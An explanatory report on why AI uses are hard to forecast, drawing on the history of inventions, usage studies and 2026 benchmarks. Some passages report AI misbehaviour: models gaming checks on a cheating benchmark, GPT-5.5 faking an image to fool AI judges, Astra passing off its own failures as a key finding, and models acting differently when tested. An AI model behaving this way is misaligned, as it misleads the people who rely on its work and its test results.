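Those who expect lasting bottlenecks rely on records of real work. Naam argues that benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while research inside companies is far messier, and that forecasters built their models before there was good data on such work. OpenAI's internal records support this, since the length of task that its agents finish reliably barely grew between March and October. AI also can't overcome a shortage of chips for experiments just by being clever. That shortage could matter a lot, since the square-root version of the model lengthens three years to 17 with equally clever AI. But Naam's data measure what agents do without help, while METR measured what people and AI achieve together, so agents can be weak on their own and still help people double their pace. Naam used little data from Anthropic because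 the company has published much less detail than OpenAI.

Events in 2027 may not settle the question quickly. In the simple model with a first doubling of six months, software quality after one year is 4.4 times its starting level if r = 1.2 and 3.6 times if r = 0.8. METR's estimate of the current pace is uncertain by a factor of more than two, so researchers could not tell the two cases apart with similar measurements. After two years the figures are 31 and 10, a large enough difference to measure, but on the rapid view AI would by then have replaced the people who do the measuring.

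## How uses of a new technology are discovered

A forecaster who knew exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2028 would still not know what people will do with them. Hinton correctly predicted that neural networks would read some scans as well as doctors, but he still gave bad advice about training radiologists. He was making predictions about a job that already existed, but many uses of a new technology belong to products and industries that don't exist when it first works, and inventors have a poor record of foreseeing them.

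In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases of this failure. He argued that even after engineers know that a device works, they still don't know how much better it will get, which other inventions people will combine it with, or who will want it. He was replying to an earlier economist, Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that the first successful sale of an invention settles the big uncertainties, so that imitators only have to follow.

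### Inventions whose uses surprised their inventors

Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. Glass fibres in the early 1960s weren't good enough to carry telephone calls, so the lawyers would have had to foresee better fibres to see the laser's value. In 1966, the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. Cables that send laser light through glass fibres carried 40,000 in 1988 and nearly 1.5 million a few years later.

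The spread of electricity also depended on other inventions. Generators became available in the early 1880s, and manufacturers soon used the cheap power to make aluminium. But factories needed electric motors and a new layout to benefit, and owners of older plants didn't want to scrap buildings that still worked. The share of American factories using electric power was only 25% in 1910 and reached 75% in 1930. Productivity gains became large only in the 1920s, 40 years after the first generators.

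Many inventions began as answers to a narrow problem. Engineers built the first steam engines to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of them only as pumps. In 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken still thought of computers as scientific instruments, and he said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s they used them for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.

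People also judged new inventions by the old ones they knew. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to ships and other places that wires couldn't reach. When someone proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use, Sunday sermons.

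Some of these judgements were reasonable for the machines of the time. In the late 1940s, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, so few customers would have wanted one. Watson failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. Even experts can miss improvements that are about to happen. In 1940, a committee of America's National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would be impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

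Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for such cases, because nobody in 1960 could have given useful probabilities for the laser's eventual uses. But he calls his evidence anecdotal. He deliberately chose important inventions and looked for failures of foresight, so his cases can't show how often people foresee uses correctly. In some of them, someone did. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, imagined a receiver in every home. Japanese and some American engineers saw that households might buy video recorders when most American companies expected to sell them to television stations. But other people could not easily tell in advance which of the many enthusiasts to believe.

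Inventions with an obvious use can also disappoint. Concorde flew passengers faster than sound, as its designers intended, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Communication satellites looked like the future of long-distance calls until fibre-optic cables began carrying many of those calls in the 1980s.

### General-purpose technologies and user inventors

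In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general-purpose technologies" for inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies spread through much of the economy, keep improving for a long time and make it worthwhile for their users to invent things of their own. Chip makers have more reason to improve chips if other companies are designing new devices for them, and those companies have more reason to design devices if they expect better chips. Each side therefore has to forecast the other's progress, and if both are cautious, they invent too little and too late.

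Early economic data are a poor guide to a technology's importance. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general-purpose technology has little effect until people have built enough equipment and skills around it, and productivity may even fall in the meantime. A useless invention would also have little effect in its early years, so forecasters can't tell from AI's small measured gains so far which kind of technology it is.

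The companies that sell a technology often learn its uses from their customers. In the 1970s, Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 111 improvements to scientific instruments. Users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of the improvements that users considered significant. They knew what they needed, and a scientist with a workshop could try an idea without waiting for a manufacturer to see a market. The pattern depends on the industry. Von Hippel later found that manufacturers had made nearly all the important improvements to tractor shovels, which few customers could rebuild themselves.

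AI systems are much closer to the scientific instruments, because people can try a new use in a few minutes by typing a request. Anthropic sells Claude Code as a tool for programmers, yet people also write blog posts with it. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single user request, while the same job takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in an ordinary chat.

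Office workers are also building their own software. Anthropic interviewed 58 business customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, for *Working with AI*, published in November 2026. According to the Japanese edition of HeadTopics, 80 of 100 in-house programs customers had built with AI automated manual work, and 20 replaced existing software. Non-technical staff mostly made tools for internal use, while engineers worked on products and infrastructure. No software company could easily have listed these programs in advance, since each one solves a problem in a particular office. Anthropic chose whom to interview, so the figures describe its customers rather than businesses in general.

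### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), the largest study of AI use so far, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. An AI model sorted the messages by topic, by whether they seemed related to paid work, and by whether the user wanted information, wanted a task done or was just expressing something. Nobody on the research team read the messages. The team checked the sorting by comparing the model's labels with human judgements on a public set of chatbot conversations. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT.

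Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, mainly because existing users changed their habits and partly because new users were different. Someone who had forecast the total perfectly in June 2024 but assumed that the mix would stay the same would have expected about 1,240 million work messages a day in June 2025. The actual number was 716 million.

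The topics also changed. The last column of the table is based on an assumed fivefold increase in total messages over the same 12 months, slightly less than the actual increase.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share of messages, July 2025 | Approximate growth in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3-fold |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% | 5-fold |
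| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 9-fold |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% | 2-fold |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 18-fold |

About half of the messages (49%) asked ChatGPT for information or advice, and 40% asked it to do something, such as draft an email. Economists who studied generative AI had focused mainly on which paid tasks it could do, and less on people using a chatbot as an adviser at home. They viewed the technology in terms of the jobs they already measured, as Bell's contemporaries had viewed the telephone.

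Every group of users, sorted by sign-up date, sent more messages per person over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to better models and to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities", but they don't estimate how much each contributed. If discovery accounts for much of the growth, the uses of AI would keep changing for years even if the models stopped improving.

### What changed between editions of the Economic Index

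The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's recurring Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared how people used Claude during a week in February with a sample from November 2025. On Claude's website, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Users were spreading from a few technical tasks to many everyday ones, such as sports results and home maintenance. Anthropic adds that some students were on holiday during the February week and that programmers had been moving from the website to Claude Code.

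Starting with the June edition, Anthropic samples conversations continuously rather than for a week at a time, and sorts them by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use was about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or roughly 39% over the whole week.

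Personal use was slightly lower in the June figures than in the February figures for the website, but only the June figures include Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer office tasks, so personal use may not have fallen. The programming figures are also hard to compare. In February, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on the website, about twice the share of technical work in June. Most of that difference may come from the new categories, since a programmer who asks for an explanation of some code now counts under explanations.

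### What usage logs cannot show

Each company has data only on its own users. Programming accounted for 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages and, in an earlier Anthropic study, about 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Those percentages have different denominators, but they differ mostly because the two companies have different customers. The ChatGPT sample also excludes business accounts, people under 18, people who weren't logged in and people who had refused to share their chats for training. Many programmers had moved to specialised tools outside the sample, so programming's small share of ChatGPT messages doesn't mean that they were using less AI.

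Logs also miss people who gave up. On Claude's website, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users, even on the same kinds of task. Practice may have made them better, or people who had little success may have left. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the logs don't record whether users sent the emails it drafted or followed its advice.

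The most common uses of a technology may not be the most valuable. Anthropic studied more than 200,000 research sessions and found that data analysis was the most common activity, at 33.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

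Counting online posts about AI has a different fault. One researcher who did this ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The message logs are the better guide here, because people probably post more readily about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that shortened an email. But 1.9% of 2.6 billion messages a day is still about 50 million, and a rare use can matter a great deal to the people involved.

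The most serious gap for a forecaster is that logs contain only what people have already tried. They can't show uses that will appear only when a model gets cheaper, a law changes or someone thinks of them.

### Rebuilt video games and songs without listeners

Some hobbyists rebuild the source code of old video games, usually to preserve or modify them, by writing code until it produces the same program as the original. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), this used to take teams of volunteers years, and by October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original. A forecaster who knew that AI does best on tasks a computer can check could have predicted this ability, but only after hearing of the hobby. The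 effect on the hobbyists was even harder to predict. On 15 October, decomp.dev, the website where they shared their progress, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work.

Many people expected AI to write songs, but they had less reason to expect that it would supply a large share of new recordings while hardly anyone listened. AI-generated tracks made up about 18% of uploads to the French streaming service Deezer in 2025, according to Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026). Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* reports that the share reached 44%, or about 75,000 tracks a day, by April 2026 and passed half on the busiest days in June. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

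Much of that listening was fake. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software plays the songs to collect royalties. If the proportion is still that high, real people playing AI music account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The flood of AI music therefore depended on how streaming services pay for music as well as on how good the songs were, and testing a music generator in 2023 would have revealed nothing about those payments.

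The number is also lower because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Listeners who chose their music on other services seem less reluctant about AI music. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that 57% of new subscribers who came from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none.

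### Shopping agents

Companies have overestimated demand for software that shops for people. In 2018, the consultancy OC&C forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through voice assistants by 2022. Also in 2018, the news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Amazon Alexa devices had bought anything by voice, and that about 90% of those buyers had not tried it again.

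Language models revived the idea. OpenAI began letting Americans buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with sellers on Etsy, but within about six months it went back to letting the shops handle payment. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site. People ask chatbots which products to buy, but few have let them make the purchase.

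Four conditions have to be met before people will shop through AI agents. The agent has to shop well. Shops have to admit it, although they would rather show customers their own pages and advertisements. Somebody has to pay when it orders the wrong item, and buyers have to want to give up choosing. A forecaster who gave each condition a 70% chance, and thought them independent, should give the whole use only a 24% chance (0.7⁴). A demonstration of the agent can raise only the first of the four probabilities.

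Anyone who dismisses shopping agents now could still be repeating Watson's error about computers, because shops and card companies can change their rules and the agents will improve.

### Were the broad categories foreseeable?

A critic of Rosenberg could answer that only the details of how people use a technology are hard to predict. Nobody predicted the Walkman, but it was easy to predict that people would want to hear music in more places. Similarly, anyone who saw a fluent language model could have guessed that people would use it for writing, information and advice, which made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Almost all the work tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, so the list of uses was hardly growing.

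Timing also supports the critic, because once people have started using a technology, forecasters can often name its main categories of use for the next few years. Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast in 1967 that business use of computers would spread, long after companies had begun to buy them. Watson made his judgement some 20 years earlier, before businesses were using computers.

The evidence about AI is weaker than it looks, though. Anthropic sorts work into a list of tasks that the US Department of Labor drew up to describe existing jobs. A new activity usually falls under the old task it most resembles, so the list could hardly show many new uses even if people were inventing them often. The ChatGPT topics are so broad that nearly any message would fit one of them.

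Knowing what people will use AI for also gives little indication of how much they will use it for each purpose. Writing, practical guidance and information together made up 79% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 and 77% a year later, but writing fell by 12 percentage points and information rose by 10. A publisher or a search engine needed to know about those shifts. Likewise, knowing that AI would make music was little help to Deezer, which had to decide how to detect and pay for tens of thousands of tracks a day.

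In June, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Users in occupations that researchers had rated as more suitable for AI said that AI could do more of their work, so the ratings got the rough order of occupations right. But the ratings were higher than what users reported, and users said AI could do more than Anthropic saw people in their occupations doing with Claude. The gap between the ratings and ordinary workers' experience is probably larger, because the people surveyed were unusually keen on AI and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

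The critic is therefore right about the next year or two for abilities that people already use. Forecasters who look further ahead have to guess which other inventions, rules and habits will develop around AI, and they have no record of use for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. A forecaster who started from Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do would have missed some of the main categories of use in 2025, as well as specific products.

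## Plausible uses of AI and the limits of what has been tested

Nobody can list the products people will build with AI in the next few years, but it is easier to guess which kinds of work AI will do first. That depends mainly on whether a computer can check the results, whether developers have practice data, whether the work can be done without physical action, whether mistakes do little harm, and whether the law permits it. A use that meets all of these conditions can spread within months of a model becoming good enough. A use that fails one or two may take years to spread, even if the model already does well in demonstrations.

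### What decides whether people can rely on AI

An automatic check helps after training as well as during it, because users can let a model try many times and keep only the answers that pass. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts will include at least one correct answer 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). A reliable check can pick out a correct answer, while a user without one has no quick way to find it among 30 answers that are mostly wrong.

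Where no such check exists, the cost of mistakes matters much more. Suppose a person can do a job properly for $50, and checking an AI's version costs $5. The AI gets one job in ten wrong, and the checker catches nine out of ten errors and redoes those jobs for $50 each. The average cost is then about $9.50 plus 1% of the cost of an undetected mistake, so the AI saves money if a mistake costs less than about $4,000. A mistake in a marketing email falls below that limit, but a mistake in a dose of medicine does not. If the AI errs only once in a thousand jobs, the limit rises to about $450,000. Greater reliability can therefore make AI worth using for more jobs even if the model learns no new skills.

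### Proofs and programs

Mathematics written for a proof checker meets the conditions almost perfectly. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step. The argument was the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995, but mathematicians had expected the Lean version to take years.

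Mathematicians can accept the proof without reading its 13 million lines if they trust Lean and confirm that the statement it checked is Fermat's theorem. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm the statement. But Lean can make mistakes. In summer 2026, a bug in its core briefly caused it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers.

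Rewriting software in another programming language comes close to this, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Jarred Sumner moved the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In another rewrite, Claude Fable 5.2 helped move a service from Python to Rust, and the new version started about 26 times faster, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 also coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents that built a prototype operating system in eight days. The prototype had no older version to compare it with, so people have to judge how good it is.

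Models can also learn to pass a check without doing the work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark of such shortcuts, which include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports probabilities of cheating on the benchmark from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A check makes AI reliable only if it is hard to pass without doing the work. Lean meets that standard much better than a typical set of software tests, which covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

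### Medicine

Hospitals hold millions of old breast scans and know which women later developed cancer, so developers have plenty of training data. But nobody can immediately confirm whether a particular reading is right, and a missed cancer can be fatal. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women therefore kept radiologists in charge. The AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. According to the full results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

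New drugs are much harder to check automatically. A computer can propose a molecule quickly, but only trials on patients show whether it works. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if all goes well. Better AI could supply more candidates for trials, but would do little to shorten this trial.

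The law is the main obstacle to AI prescriptions, and Utah has begun to relax its rules. In October 2026, the state started a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

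If none of the first 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators can accept that uncertainty for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. The same evidence would be far too weak for blood thinners, so success in Utah would not show that AI can safely prescribe other drugs.

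### Robots in factories and homes

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces a hand uses to fold laundry. Robot developers have to collect that data themselves, and a robot that makes a mistake while practising can break things or hurt someone.

Factory work is easier for robots because it repeats the same movements in the same place. In November 2025, the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 11 months. Household chores are harder because every kitchen is different. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, and planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it could not yet do.

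AI may design physical objects well before it can handle them reliably. Business Today reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working devices, including a USB speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, while a company called Diode supported the manufacturing.

| Use | Can a computer check the result? | Practice data | Physical work | Cost of a mistake | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Almost completely | Plentiful | None | Low, since Lean rejects errors | Not needed |
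| Software rewrites | Mostly, against the old program | Plentiful | None | Depends on the program | Rarely needed |
| Breast screening | No, cancers can take years to appear | Plentiful | Staff take the scans | A missed cancer | Approval as a medical device |
| Acne prescriptions | No | Mostly private records | None | Usually mild | Special state permission |
| AI-designed drugs | Only through trials | Few successful drugs | Laboratories and trials | Serious illness or death | Approval as a medicine |
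| Household robots | Sometimes | Scarce | Nearly all of it | Breakage or injury | Product safety rules |

The conditions don't give a single ranking of uses, because one unmet condition can outweigh four that are met. A forecaster also has to consider which conditions are likely to change. A state can change its prescribing rules in one legislative session, but robot developers need years to collect enough practice data.

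### The jagged frontier in 2023

These conditions compare whole uses, but AI's abilities also vary within a single job. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally difficult to a person. The phrase comes from a 2023 working paper about a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisited the experiment when the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026.

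The researchers first measured how well each consultant worked, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which involved brainstorming, analysis and persuasive writing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had initially scored in the bottom half improved by 31%, and those in the top half improved by 11%.

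The other assignment was a brand strategy case that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Its spreadsheet data supported one conclusion, but clues in the interview notes supported another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and the prompt overview. GPT-4 handled the numbers well but missed the clues in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis.

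The consultants had no sign that the second assignment was different. A company that had tested GPT-4 only on the product launch would have expected gains on the brand case too, and a little training in writing prompts would have made its results on that case worse. The experiment included only one assignment outside the frontier, so it could not show how common such losses are.

### The jagged frontier in 2026

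The boundary of what AI can do has moved a long way since GPT-4, but it is still uneven. Epoch AI tests this by grading models on its own work, to the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria and a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back.

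The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it made basic charts well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

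*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

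Choosing between research proposals is even harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written, then tested whether other models preferred the same ones. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although AI had by then solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

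The safety researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when they first scored the proposals on their own. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only confident judgements, and to 77% once only pairs of proposals with a large difference in scores remained. The test therefore measures agreement with experts on their clearest cases, not whether a proposal would have worked. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Still, the contrast with mathematics fits the conditions above, since no program can check whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

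Freelance jobs lie between these extremes. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, worth $144,000 in total. An AI system passes a project if human evaluators rate its work at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the top pass rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, and IT Brew put it at about a fifth in October. When the evaluators tried using AI judges instead, the score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and a judge had to open its 3D model to notice that the model was flawed.

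Weak judgement makes other weaknesses worse, because a system that can't recognise bad work can't correct it. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 experiment, gives an example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden. He thought the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them itself. Mollick calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it is as good as most experts at many tasks on a computer but well behind them in taste and judgement.

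Newer models don't always close these gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what its user wants, a weakness he thought had disappeared. Performance is also uneven between fields that both suit automatic checking. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

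People's abilities are uneven too, but employers know the usual pattern. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can normally follow instructions and notice when an experiment has returned no data. AI's strengths don't come in the same combinations, so a forecaster can't infer from an impressive result that the model has the ordinary skills a person would need to achieve it.

### Elicitation

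Nobody, including the company that trained it, knows everything a released model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more running time or running several copies together. In an early example from 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems given to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. With no change to the model, its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. A researcher who tested it with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it was poor at problems with several steps. Companies later trained reasoning models to work step by step without such a prompt.

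Software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games that people can solve, but when it launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, measured GPT-6 Astra at 63%, and at 99% with an OpenAI adapter, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. R&D World reports that the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, and that the improvement took a lot of computing power. Both scores are correct, so a forecaster drawing a single trend line has to choose between them.

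Teams of agents are the newest method. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by more than 90% in its internal tests on research questions. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* adds that such a system processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also warned that teams were less suited to programming, because the steps in programming often depend on one another. By November 2026, a team of more than 1,000 agents had built the prototype operating system.

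The Fermat projects show how much agents' success depends on organisation. Mereja reports that the first team of agents stalled because they lost track of the state of the project, and succeeded once they had Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which results depend on which. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried again in November with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2, without such a platform.

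The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, a short outline of the standard approach and 47 lemmas (minor results) from earlier work. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up five database tables for sharing out tasks and recording results. After 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead agent then postponed 47 of the remaining 57 statements, which its helpers judged too hard for the time allowed, and put nearly all the agents on the other ten, which they finished in about 70 minutes.

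The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. One agent had estimated the chance of completing it at less than 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead agent assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, some nested ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. Running time and teamwork had therefore enabled the system to do something that one of its agents had considered very unlikely.

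The new proof was a seventh as long as the September one and took a third of the output, about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) instead of 6 billion. That comparison slightly overstates the newer model's improvement, because the agents started with lemmas and lessons from the first attempt. At the list price of $40 per million output tokens that Business Today gives for Fable 5.2, the output alone would cost about $80,000. Most users will never see this ability because they won't pay for it.

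Extra resources help only if the agents use them well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day because of poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for running models unspent, although the experimenters had encouraged them to use it.

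Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea and couldn't make use of criticism. The difference matters for forecasting because better software around the same model might solve the second problem within months, while a lack of creativity might need a new training method.

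Elicitation can also fail because a model behaves differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could do this, but they no longer trusted a poor test result as proof that the models couldn't.

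### What nobody has tested

People who build benchmarks tend to choose work that is valuable and easy to grade. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 areas such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter most elsewhere (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). That is a sensible way to track the best models, but it gives a planning office or a letting agent little evidence of how well AI would do their work. The US Department of Labor lists nearly 20,000 work tasks, and most have no test of their own.

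AI models also perform poorly on long projects. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, imitates office projects that last several weeks and produce thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. In June 2026, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the benchmark's 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, which makes their failures harder to notice.

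Even that benchmark gives the model a fixed set of documents. In a real project, customers change their minds and suppliers fail to deliver, partly in response to what the AI has done. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and produced a newsletter for equipment sellers, based on public agendas from 201 local governments. He would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them good value, so it is unknown how well the model would have run it.

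Some uses of AI have not been tested because the tests would take too long. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so nobody can have watched it run anything for a year, and companies will probably have replaced it before such a trial could end. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their slower forecasts if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. This signal is useful because it can appear quickly, whereas an equivalent signal for managing a company or teaching a child to read would take years.

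Group settings have received less attention than single users. Most benchmarks give one system a single request and judge the result by a single standard. People in a committee, a family or a hospital ward want and know different things, and may not say what they want. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned a single user's wishes, and the problem is harder with a group. But an AI system can process what everyone says at once and doesn't get tired, so AI might handle groups better than its record with single users suggests.

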